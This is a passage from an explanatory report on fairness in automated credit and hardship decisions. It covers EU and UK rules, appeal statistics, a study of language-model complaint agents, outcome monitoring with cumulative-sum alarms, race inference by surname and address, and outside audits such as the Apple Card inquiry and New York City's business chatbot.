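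In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions, but lenders often couldn't explain the scores. The court's reasoning might also apply to a hardship model whose recommendations staff accept 95% of the time, although in that case the recommendation and the final decision come from one company.

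SmarterArticles describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator turned away a customer, known in court papers as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every step in the calculation would be enough.

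The judgment also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to recourse, but the explanation doesn't have to be something she can act on. For example, it might be enough to tell a 25-year-old that she would have passed at age 40. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

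Under an EU consumer-credit directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can also ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 that would make automated decisions easier to justify. The draft would make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. If a refused borrower asked for her file to prepare a discrimination claim, a company might call her request abusive. The current text applies unless the European Parliament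 and the member states agree to change it.

The UK has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026, companies can make significant automated decisions in most situations if they tell the customer and let her give her views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. If Dana lived in the UK, a fully automated refusal could therefore fall under the stricter rules because she mentioned her hospital bill, while the looser rules would apply to a customer who wrote only about losing his job.

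### Outside complaints and court

If the issuer turns her down again, Dana can complain to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to companies for a response, or to Colorado's attorney general. Neither has to take up her case. British customers have a better option in the free Financial Ombudsman Service. They can usually go to it if the company has not resolved their complaint within eight weeks, and its decision binds the company if the customer accepts it.

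Dana can't sue over a missing or useless Colorado notice, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine confirm. She can sue under federal credit law over a defective loan notice. Under that law, an individual can recover actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and lawyers' fees. However, many US card agreements send such disputes to private arbitration.

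She could also bring a discrimination claim under Colorado's older statutes. But proving discrimination usually requires knowing how the issuer treated other people, and she knows only how it treated her. A specific and accurate reason may be her best clue. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, described notices as a tool to "prevent and identify discrimination".

### How many refusals appeals reverse

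US health insurance has some of the best public figures on appeals. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers, which are private companies covering older and disabled Americans, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health-policy research organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, 2025). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

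People who appeal are not a random sample, so a reversal rate of about four-fifths among appeals doesn't mean that four-fifths of all the refusals were wrong. Those who appeal may have stronger cases, more serious illnesses or doctors who are willing to do the paperwork. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because the appeal may have included a document that the insurer hadn't seen.

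The insurers reversed 0.117 × 0.817, or about 9.6%, of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, to about 98%, if all of those were wrong. Only a review of a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed could narrow that range.

People who buy their own cover appeal even less. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), KFF found that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, refused 19% of claims for in-network care. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of those refusals, and insurers upheld 56% of them on appeal, so appeals reversed fewer than one refusal in 200. A company therefore can't treat a lack of appeals as evidence of good decisions. The low appeal rate doesn't prove that people gave up on valuable claims either, because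 many of the claims were probably small and some patients may not have owed anything.

The same arithmetic limits how many of the card issuer's customers appeals can help. If 5% of the 420 extra customers refused in group B appeal and half of them succeed, about 10 refusals are overturned and the other 410 stand.

Appeals also do little to reduce the gap between the groups, because group A's customers appeal too.

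| Share of refused customers who appeal (half succeed) | Group A's final approval rate | Group B's final approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 points |
| 5% of each group | 70.8% | 63.9% | 6.8 points |
| 10% of group A, 5% of group B | 71.5% | 63.9% | 7.6 points |

The outcome in the last row is a realistic worry. Appealing takes time, confidence and the ability to write a persuasive letter, and a model that penalises halting English will refuse more of the people who struggle most to write one. The issuer can make appealing easier by accepting appeals by phone and in other languages, and by not asking for documents it already has. But even if 40% of the 420 appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, 336 customers would remain refused. To help them, the issuer has to reopen cases without waiting for anyone to ask.

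### Appeals handled by language models

Companies can cut the cost of appeals by letting a language model handle them, but an appeal may be worthless if the same model made the original recommendation. A model that consistently misreads a customer's letter will misread it again. If the model would grant the request in 70% of its readings of the same letter, most customers who appeal will win without adding any information, while equally deserving customers who accept the first refusal get nothing.

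A different model avoids some of this but may handle the conversation badly. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on complaints drawn from 2,500 scenarios involving airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. They based the scenarios on real complaints posted on X. Another language model played the customer and revealed the full story gradually, depending on how the agent responded. GPT-5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether the outcome was fair.

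The models tended to offer compensation before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B offered it in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best performers, did so within two replies in 79% of conversations. The models scored better on all three measures when they were given the whole story at the start.

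An early offer could harm a customer like Dana. Suppose the issuer's chatbot apologises and offers to refund a $30 late fee. She accepts because she needs the money, the software marks the complaint as resolved, and nobody reopens her request for lower payments. Customer acceptance is therefore a poor measure of fairness. In the airline scenarios, simulated customers accepted Llama 3.3's resolutions 71% of the time, although its average score was 2.4 out of 5.

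The models also often failed to ask passive customers for necessary information, while aggressive customers could push them into giving away too much. Ng and colleagues didn't compare protected groups, but if members of one group are more likely to be deferential with a bank, this weakness could lead to a disparity between groups. The issuer can test for it by giving its chatbot timid and forceful versions of the same appeal.

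Written procedures raised GPT-5's average score on the same scale from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 3.50 to 3.90. Adding examples of past cases to the procedures removed most of the gain, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling the two. Extra training raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 2.95 to 3.58, while the compensation it offered fell by almost half.

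The experiment doesn't compare the models with human staff, so it can't show whether they are worse than the people they would replace. It also leaves out company policy manuals and account systems. Its customers mostly want redress for bad service, which is different from asking a lender to change a decision. Ng and colleagues strongly discourage fully automated complaint handling in consequential settings without human oversight and safeguards for customers.

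For hardship appeals, the issuer could use a language model to record the customer's explanation at any hour, in the customer's own language, and list any missing documents. The model could also grant clear cases immediately. If it would refuse, the appeal should go to a person who has the original letter, the first decision and everything the customer has added since. Before the appeal is sent on, the model should show Dana its record of what she said, because it can leave out a hospital bill just as the first summary did.

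## Monitoring outcomes after deployment

Most refused customers never appeal, so a company that waits for complaints will miss most of its unfair refusals. It has to compare outcomes between groups itself, and keep doing so after launch, because a supplier may replace the model, a manager may reword the instructions, or the mix of customers may change.

### What to log for each decision

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the European law, includes a requirement that high-risk systems automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The Act lists specific fields to record only for certain biometric systems, so a lender has to choose its own.

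| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The letter and documents, exactly as the model received them | Rerunning old cases through a new model |
| The dated model version, its instructions and any cut-off | Matching a change in results to a change in the system |
| The model's full output, including summaries and reasons | Separating the model's part in a gap from the staff's part |
| What the employee opened, how long she took and what she changed | Checking whether review was real |
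| The final decision, its terms and the date the customer heard | Comparing approvals, prices and delays |
| Later payments, appeals, complaints and corrections | Counting errors |

The stored letters are the most useful item when a gap suddenly widens. Suppose the invented card issuer's supplier updates the hardship model in the same week that a large employer of group B customers closes. Approvals for group B fall, and either event could be the cause. The issuer can run last month's letters through the new version and compare the results with the old outputs in its log. If the gap grows on the same letters, the update caused at least part of the change; if it doesn't, the new requests probably differ from the old ones.

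The issuer's summariser currently deletes each summary when a case closes, so the issuer has to change that setting first. The log will contain hospital bills and other private details, which is a good reason to limit who can open it and to set a deletion date. Any record of customers' groups should be kept in a separate file, linked only by case number and hidden from the model and the reviewers.

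### What to compare

A company can approve two groups equally often and still give them different terms, so comparing approval rates is not enough. One of the mortgage models described earlier approved everybody but charged Black applicants more. For hardship relief, the terms to compare are the size and length of the payment reduction.

Delays can also cost customers money. Suppose both groups wait five days on average for an answer, but 10% of group A and 25% of group B wait more than seven days and have to pay a late fee. In a month with 6,000 requests from group B, 1,500 of its customers pay the fee, 900 more than at group A's rate. An issuer that compared only average waits would miss this difference.

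The issuer should also keep counting staff overrides in each direction. Complaints are harder to interpret because, as with appeals, a low number doesn't prove that the decisions were good. It helps to compare how often the issuer upholds each group's complaints. If it upholds a far larger share of group B's, people in that group may be complaining only when their case is overwhelming.

### The outcomes a lender never sees

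Errors are hardest to compare, because a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. The table shows an invented lender that treats two equally creditworthy groups very differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Approved | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 6,650 (95%) | 5,700 (95%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 1,350 | 2,300 |
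| Share of all repayers refused | 17% | 29% |

The lender knows how many people applied, how many it approved and how many of those repaid. From this, its model looks equally accurate for both groups, because 95% of approved borrowers in each group repay. The lender can't see the figures in the last two rows, which show that it refuses applicants who would have repaid far more often in group B. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the people it refused have no loans to repay.

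A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but credit bureau records can show how some of them handled loans from other lenders. The records don't show this for applicants whom every lender refused. Those who borrowed elsewhere may have had harsher terms, which make a loan harder to repay.

The lender could also approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse. If it did this for 200 applicants from each group, about 90 from group A and 115 from group B would repay. That gap of 12.5 percentage points is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the model is stricter with group B. About 195 of the 400 borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender, though keeping the loans small would limit the damage.

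A customer's later payments are poor evidence of whether the issuer was right to refuse her hardship request. If she stops paying, the refusal may have caused the default, and if she keeps paying, she may still have needed the help. The issuer therefore needs its expert panel to keep deciding a random sample of cases after launch, as it did before.

### Finding out customers' groups

The issuer can make these comparisons only if it knows which customers belong to which group. It can work out age from customers' dates of birth, but race is much harder to determine. As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, US law requires mortgage lenders to collect this information but generally bars other lenders from asking for it.

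Where asking is legal, most people may still decline to answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race or ethnicity for only about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey. People who answer may differ from those who don't. The researchers' statistical correction for this got the direction of a bias right but not its size. A customer asking for lower payments may also stay silent for fear that her answer will count against her. The issuer would probably get more answers by asking after the decision, on a separate form that explains who will see them.

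Alternatively, a trusted third party can hold the group data and never give it to the company. The company sends the third party case numbers and decisions, and gets back only totals for each group. Xin and colleagues consider this potentially more reliable than guessing customers' race, and cite a 2023 UK government report that recommends it. Airbnb used an outside partner when it measured how often hosts accepted guests of different races.

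LinkedIn achieves a similar separation inside one company. Its fairness team holds estimates of members' race, and a product team holds the results of the system under test. Each team uses its own secret key to scramble the member identifiers in both sets of records. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member's two records get the same code. The fairness team can then match them without learning whose they are. The product team also encrypts its results in a way that lets the fairness team weight and add them without decrypting them. The product team then decrypts only the totals.

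When Osoba and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known gaps, its estimates were within 0.0003 of the true values. On two real ranking systems, it found no statistically significant racial differences. That result is weaker than it sounds because the confidence intervals don't allow for errors in the race estimates. The team also treats overlapping intervals as a sign of no disparity, although two 95% intervals can overlap when the difference between groups is significant. Testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary program, so a mid-sized lender may prefer an outside partner.

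### Inferring group membership from surname and address

LinkedIn's race estimates come mostly from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a customer's surname who belong to each group, then adjusts that share for where she lives, using Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, address) = P(group | surname) × P(address | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups.

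Suppose 30% of people with a customer's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 members of group B and 0.5 in every 10,000 members of group A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for B and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for A, so the probability that she belongs to group B is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.35), or 63%. A company can label her B, or count her as 63% of a person in group B and 37% of a person in group A. Osoba and colleagues use fractional counts, which avoid assigning anyone a race.

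BISG assumes that, within each group, surname and address are unrelated. Relatives who share a name and live near each other break that assumption. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a competing method, cites research in which BISG mislabelled 15.1% of Florida voters. BISG also needs detailed census tables, and Osoba and colleagues doubt that it would transfer easily to Europe, where countries record ethnicity differently or not at all.

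#### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose the issuer labels its customers this way, and 90% of those it labels A and 75% of those it labels B really belong to those groups. The true approval rates are 70% and 63%. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the decisions, the issuer will see these rates:

- labelled A: 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 63% = 69.3%
- labelled B: 0.75 × 63% + 0.25 × 70% = 64.75%

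The true gap of seven points appears as 4.55 points because each label mixes in some people from the other group. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.65 (0.90 + 0.75 − 1). If the issuer knows how accurate its labels are, it can divide 4.55 by 0.65 to recover the true gap.

The accuracy figures in this example are realistic. In Xin and colleagues' data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, 86% of the people whom a version of the method labelled white, and 74% of those it labelled Black, had described themselves that way. (This version also uses first names.)

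#### How inference can exaggerate a gap

Dividing by 0.65 can mislead if the labelling mistakes are related to the decisions. Suppose the hardship model penalises certain postcodes and the issuer uses the same postcodes to guess customers' groups. A group A customer who lives in a mostly group B area is then more likely to be both refused and mislabelled.

In the extreme case, everyone with the same label has the same chance of approval, whatever their true group. With the same labelling accuracy and the same true approval rates of 70% and 63%, the issuer would approve 71.2% of customers labelled A and 60.6% of those labelled B. The measured gap would be 10.6 points when the true gap is seven, and dividing it by 0.65 would raise it to 16.3.

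Xin and colleagues found both effects in real data. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver, which varied only by postcode, age and sex. When they used the race that voters had reported, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. They calculated that mislabelling alone would shrink this gap to $1.71, but when they used the inferred labels with the actual premiums, the gap was $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the inferred labels slightly reduced the gap, from $3.55 to $3.32. Controlling for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment didn't remove the exaggeration for Black voters.

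The errors can also be large in lending. *STRATA* cites a 2024 study of small-business loans in which these errors biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

Leaving out the address is one way to reduce the problem. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a method that uses only surnames and remains reliable when addresses affect approvals, though its estimates are less precise. The method works only if surnames don't affect approvals within a group. *ℓBISG* (2026), which infers groups from lists of names, gives a formula for the error that results when they do.

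The card issuer has this difficulty because its paired test found that the hardship model penalises names typical of group B. Removing names before the model reads the letters would stop that penalty and make the surname method more reliable. In the meantime, the issuer can use inferred groups to decide where to investigate, but not to establish how large the gap is.

### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

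European companies face a stricter version of the same problem because the GDPR generally forbids them to process "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, which they would need to check for several kinds of discrimination. Until July 2026, the AI Act's exception for bias detection applied only to providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so a bank that used another company's credit model couldn't rely on it.

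The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation's stated reason is that harmful bias can also come from how a company uses a system, and from systems that are not high-risk. The issuer's European branch can therefore use the exception even if its hardship model is not a credit assessment.

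The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions and the GDPR's ordinary rules.

| Condition | What it would mean for the issuer |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | Explain why a paired test with invented names is not enough |
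| Limits on reuse, with strong security and pseudonyms | Store ethnicity under a code, out of the marketing team's reach |
| Strict, documented access | Name the few people who may open the file and log each visit |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Be careful with outside partners |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | Keep weekly totals and delete individual records |
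| Written reasons why the processing was necessary | Record them before starting |

Monitoring easily meets the first condition, because a paired test can't show how many real customers from each group the company refuses.

The fourth is more awkward because it seems to rule out sending ethnicity data to a trusted third party, as researchers recommend. A partner that collected the answers itself and returned only totals might be acceptable, but a company should get legal advice before relying on that.

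According to the National Law Review, a joint opinion from Europe's data protection authorities in January 2026 recommended keeping the exception narrow, with processing allowed only where strictly necessary, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text largely follows that advice. It also states that the extension doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, so a company can still choose not to check unless another law requires it to. The text does nothing to get customers to disclose their ethnicity.

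### Telling a real change from a bad week

Suppose the issuer has replaced its hardship model, and the gap between the groups has settled at one percentage point. It now makes 5,000 decisions a week, 3,500 for group A and 1,500 for group B. Even if nothing changes, the weekly gap will move around by chance. With an overall approval rate of 67.9%, its standard error is

√[0.679 × 0.321 × (1/3,500 + 1/1,500)] = 0.0144, or about 1.4 points.

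A supplier's update then raises the true gap to three points. If all of the increase falls on group B, 30 more of its customers are refused every week.

The simplest alarm goes off when one week's gap is three standard errors above the normal 1 point, or 1 + 3 × 1.44 = 5.3 points. After the update the gap averages 3 points, so the alarm goes off only if a week's gap is at least another 2.3 points (1.61 standard errors) higher by chance, which happens in about 5.4% of weeks. On average, the issuer will wait about 19 weeks for the alarm and refuse about 570 extra customers in the meantime.

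This alarm is slow because it forgets each week as soon as the week is over. A run of six fairly bad weeks is strong evidence of a change, even if none of them is extreme. A cumulative-sum alarm, usually called CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. Each week the issuer does the following:

1. It subtracts the normal gap of one point from this week's gap and divides by 1.44, to express the excess in standard errors.
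2. It subtracts a reference value of 0.69 and adds the result to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, it resets it to zero. If the total is above four, it raises the alarm.

The issuer wants to catch a change of two points, or 1.39 standard errors, so the reference value is half that, 0.69. The total tends to fall by 0.69 in a normal week and to rise by about as much in a week after the update. The table shows invented figures for six weeks after the update.

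| Week | Gap (points) | Excess (standard errors) | Excess minus 0.69 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.15 | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.42 | −0.27 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 4.33 |

The alarm goes off in week six, although no single week came near 5.3 points.

A standard approximation gives the average wait for any such alarm. Let *d* be the average weekly change in the total and *b* the threshold plus 1.17. The average number of weeks is then

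(e^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) / (2*d*²).

After the update, *d* is 0.70 and *b* is 5.17, so the formula gives 6.4 weeks until the alarm. About 190 extra customers are refused in that time, a third as many as with the simple alarm. Before the update, *d* is −0.69, and the formula gives about 1,300 weeks, or 25 years, between false alarms, compared with about 14 years for the simple alarm. The cumulative sum is therefore faster and less prone to false alarms here.

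These averages depend on knowing the normal gap. If it is actually 1.5 points and the issuer enters 1, false alarms will occur about every 130 weeks instead of every 1,300. The issuer also needs to decide whether the normal gap is acceptable, because an alarm that measures change will miss unfairness that was there from the start.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* addresses that second problem by measuring against a fixed standard. Its cumulative sum adds up the amount by which the gap exceeds ten percentage points plus a small allowance. The study tested this on 21 combinations of model and dataset after an adjustment meant to make them fairer. The monitor flagged nine within two steps of launch because the adjustment had never brought them under the standard. Another five met the standard at first and were flagged seven to eight steps into a simulated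 decline. The remaining seven were never flagged, including one whose gap rose to about 13 points but didn't stay there long enough to trigger a flag. Because all the declines were simulated, the study doesn't show how well the method works on a real lender's data.

### What recent monitors guarantee

A weekly check needs a different kind of statistical guarantee from a one-time test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If a company calculates a separate interval each week, the chance that at least one misses in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

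*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors with either of two kinds of guarantee. The weaker guarantee is a 95% probability that the interval is right at whichever single moment the company checks. The stronger one requires wider intervals but gives a 95% probability that every interval is right, including all future ones, so the company can check as often as it likes. In simulations of a bank's lending and a college's admissions, the monitors updated their estimates in under a millisecond per decision.

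The proofs assume that the system doesn't change, so these monitors are better at measuring a stable gap than at detecting a supplier's update. An estimate based on the whole history would react slowly. If the gap were one point for a year and then three points for ten weeks, the average over all 62 weeks would be only 1.3. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a more basic limit. Without assumptions about how the world changes, a monitor can't establish that decisions will stay fair indefinitely, though it can easily estimate how fair a finite run of them has been.

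*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for models that predict loan defaults, and its guarantee also holds no matter how often the lender checks. A recession can make an accurate model look broken because defaults rise everywhere. This monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether they fell on the loans the model had rated as riskier, so it can distinguish a failing model from a bad economy. It doesn't compare groups, though a lender could presumably run it on each group separately.

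*KAISEN* (2026) applies cumulative sums to gaps in error rates between groups of patients, and reports the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a change. Anyone buying a monitor should ask for both figures, because a supplier can improve either one by making the other worse. The paper describes its work as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

FairMon, a free tool from the CISPA research centre in Germany, is designed to make monitoring easy. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) describe how a user can write a fairness rule in one line, such as an alarm when two groups' approval rates differ by more than a set amount. The tool reads a stream of decisions, plots the rates as they change and marks each violation in red. It can use the whole history of decisions or only recent ones, and using only recent ones would show the effect of a supplier's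 update much sooner.

The researchers tried FairMon on Google Play's content moderation decisions for December 2025. Software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators were working. This pattern was visible without anyone having to complain, and a lender could look for the same thing in its own reviews. But FairMon's alarms compare an estimate with a fixed limit, so the user has to choose a limit that chance alone won't often exceed.

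### Small groups and many comparisons

When a group is small, chance alone can make a gap in error rates look large. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested one model on records that included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The largest difference in error rates between groups was 100 percentage points. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, it was about 30 percentage points.

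Suppose the issuer gets 40 requests a month from a small religious group. The standard error of that group's gap is about 7.4 points, so a true gap of seven points would be indistinguishable from chance in any one month. The issuer would need about 350 requests, or nearly nine months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Ferrara uses Bayesian methods for groups this small and marks out a "no-power zone", in which unfairness can't be detected even if it exists. Reporting such a result as "unknown" is more honest than reporting it as "no significant difference".

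FairMon can steady a small group's rate by pulling it towards an expected value. If a group has made three requests and had none granted, its raw approval rate is 0%. Adding 20 imaginary requests, approved at the usual 70% rate, makes it 14/23, or 61%. This prevents a false alarm, but it would also delay the alarm if the group were being treated unfairly.

LinkedIn got more statistical power by combining Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group for one of its tests. That can hide a problem that affects only one of these groups. Reading the cases is a better solution for the issuer's small group. Forty requests a month might produce 14 refusals, and at six minutes each a person can reread them all in under an hour and a half.

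Large companies have the opposite problem of too many comparisons. If the issuer checks eight pairs of groups on six measures, it makes 48 comparisons. A weekly alarm at two standard errors in either direction would produce about two false alarms a week, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. With 48 cumulative sums like the one above, a false alarm would come about every 27 weeks. Raising the threshold from four to six would reduce that to about one every eight years, but the average delay in catching the two-point change would grow from six weeks to nine. For measures where a mistake could lead to someone losing her home, the issuer may prefer to keep the lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

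### Who answers the alarm

Each alarm needs a named owner, a deputy for holidays and a deadline for the first response, because warnings sent to a shared mailbox can go unanswered. The owner shouldn't be the manager whose targets depend on the model staying in use.

She also needs the power to act before she knows the cause. The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The issuer can suspend only the hardship model's refusals and have staff decide those cases, without stopping the model completely.

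The investigation should begin with the data, because a broken feed or a change in how the issuer infers customers' groups can produce a gap that isn't real. The owner then checks the log for a new model version or new instructions, reruns old letters and looks at whether staff overrides have changed. She records her findings, even if she concludes that the alarm was false. If she attributes several alarms in a row to seasonal variation, somebody else should check that explanation.

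The issuer can test this arrangement the way it tests its reviewers. It takes a copy of the decision log, changes enough results to create a three-point gap, and feeds the copy to the monitor without telling the owner. The test measures how long the software takes to raise the alarm and how long a person then takes to reach the point of suspending refusals. If the cumulative sum takes six weeks and the owner takes another ten, a better statistical method will do little to shorten the delay.

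## How unfairness is detected from outside the company

A company's own monitoring helps only if the company wants to know whether its decisions are unfair. Customers, journalists, researchers and regulators can look for unfairness without the company's consent, though most of them see much less of the process than the company does.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
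|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | The customer's own experience | What happened to one customer | How often it happens, or why |
| Test customers | A service open to the public | That staff or software treated two matched people differently | How the company treats its real customers overall |
| Automated queries | A chatbot or model that anyone can question many times | That answers differ, and often which words make them differ | How many customers lost out |
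| Public data | Published decisions that include customers' groups | A gap across all those decisions | That no unpublished factor explains the gap |
| Regulators' demands for records | Legal power over the company | Whether similar customers got similar decisions | Anything that depends on data the company never kept |
| Disclosure in lawsuits | A claim strong enough to survive an early motion to dismiss | Much the same, plus what managers knew | Anything that depends on data the company never kept |

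### Complaints and the Apple Card

In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score. He said staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, then reported that his limit was 10 times his wife's.

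New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry within days. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits, had to hand over its records, including data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied. In March 2021, the department reported that men and women with similar credit records had received similar results and that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could also give lawful reasons for the limits of the people who had complained, such as their debts or credit histories. Many couples had assumed that sharing finances entitled them to the same limit, but the bank assessed each person separately. Someone who had mostly used a spouse's cards could have a much thinner credit record than the spouse.

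The department did criticise the bank for poor transparency and customer service. Customers who asked why their limit was low often couldn't get a useful answer, so they had little reason to believe the decision was fair.

The complaints were accurate about the credit limits but, on the regulator's evidence, wrong about the cause. They were still worth investigating, because nobody outside the bank could have ruled out discrimination without the data. It takes records from many customers to find out whether a complaint points to a pattern. The department's conclusion covers only New York applicants and the legal definition of discrimination. It does not settle whether judging spouses separately is a good policy when one of them has always held the accounts.

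Complaint counts can't replace those records. Suppose 1% of the customers refused by the invented card issuer complain in public. Group A would produce 42 complaints a month and group B only 22, although the issuer refuses a larger share of group B. Group A complains more because it is larger, and an outsider who doesn't know how many people in each group asked for help could easily conclude that the issuer treats group A worse.

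Regulators can get those totals, as New York did from Goldman Sachs and Massachusetts did from the student lender Earnest. But they can't get records that a company didn't keep, such as the card issuer's deleted summaries.

### Test customers and public records

Fair-housing groups in the US have used test customers for decades. They send two people, one Black and one white, with similar incomes and references to ask about the same flat, and compare what the landlord offers each of them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a tester who receives false information about housing can sue, even if she never meant to rent.

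The method works less well for credit. Lying on a loan application to a bank is a federal crime, so testers usually ask about loans without applying. They can learn whether a lender's chatbot encourages one person and discourages another, but not whether the lender's scoring model would have approved them. Testing a hardship model this way is nearly impossible, because a tester would need a card, a debt and a believable hardship. Tests also usually involve few pairs of testers. Twenty pairs can reveal blatant differences, but by the paired-test arithmetic given earlier, they would almost certainly miss a gap of two or three percentage points.

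Public mortgage records include applicants' race and sex, so anyone can analyse millions of real cases. The Markup, an investigative news site, did this in 2021 and found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders' trade groups objected that the records leave out credit scores. This is a reasonable objection to treating the figure as proof of discrimination, but the lenders have the scores and could have published their own analysis. No comparable public records exist for credit cards, refunds or hardship requests.

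### New York City's business chatbot

A chatbot is easier to test from outside, because anybody can ask it questions. In March 2024, The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had launched to advise businesses on the law. Its reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of government rent assistance. The chatbot answered that they did not, but New York City forbids landlords to refuse tenants because of how they pay, with a few exceptions.

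The Markup got a correct answer at one point in its testing, but when ten of its staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Repeating the question mattered because the city could otherwise have dismissed the mistake as a fluke.

This test needed no comparison between groups, since the advice was wrong no matter who asked. It proved that the chatbot gave discriminatory advice, but not that any landlord followed it. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026, the month he became mayor, Zohran Mamdani announced that he planned to shut it down.

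The chatbot also wrongly said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, an error that Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) mention in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They themselves audited a shopping assistant for a problem that a few questions would probably miss.

### The audit of Amazon's Rufus

Rufus answers shoppers' questions in Amazon's app. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke wanted to know whether it worked equally well for people who write in different dialects of English. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as examples, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?"

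To produce equivalent questions, the researchers used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English using grammatical rules that linguists have documented for each dialect. They kept the original questions and made versions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. One African American English version of the jacket question was "this here jacket machine washable?" They did not use a language model for the rewriting because earlier research had found that language models exaggerate dialects.

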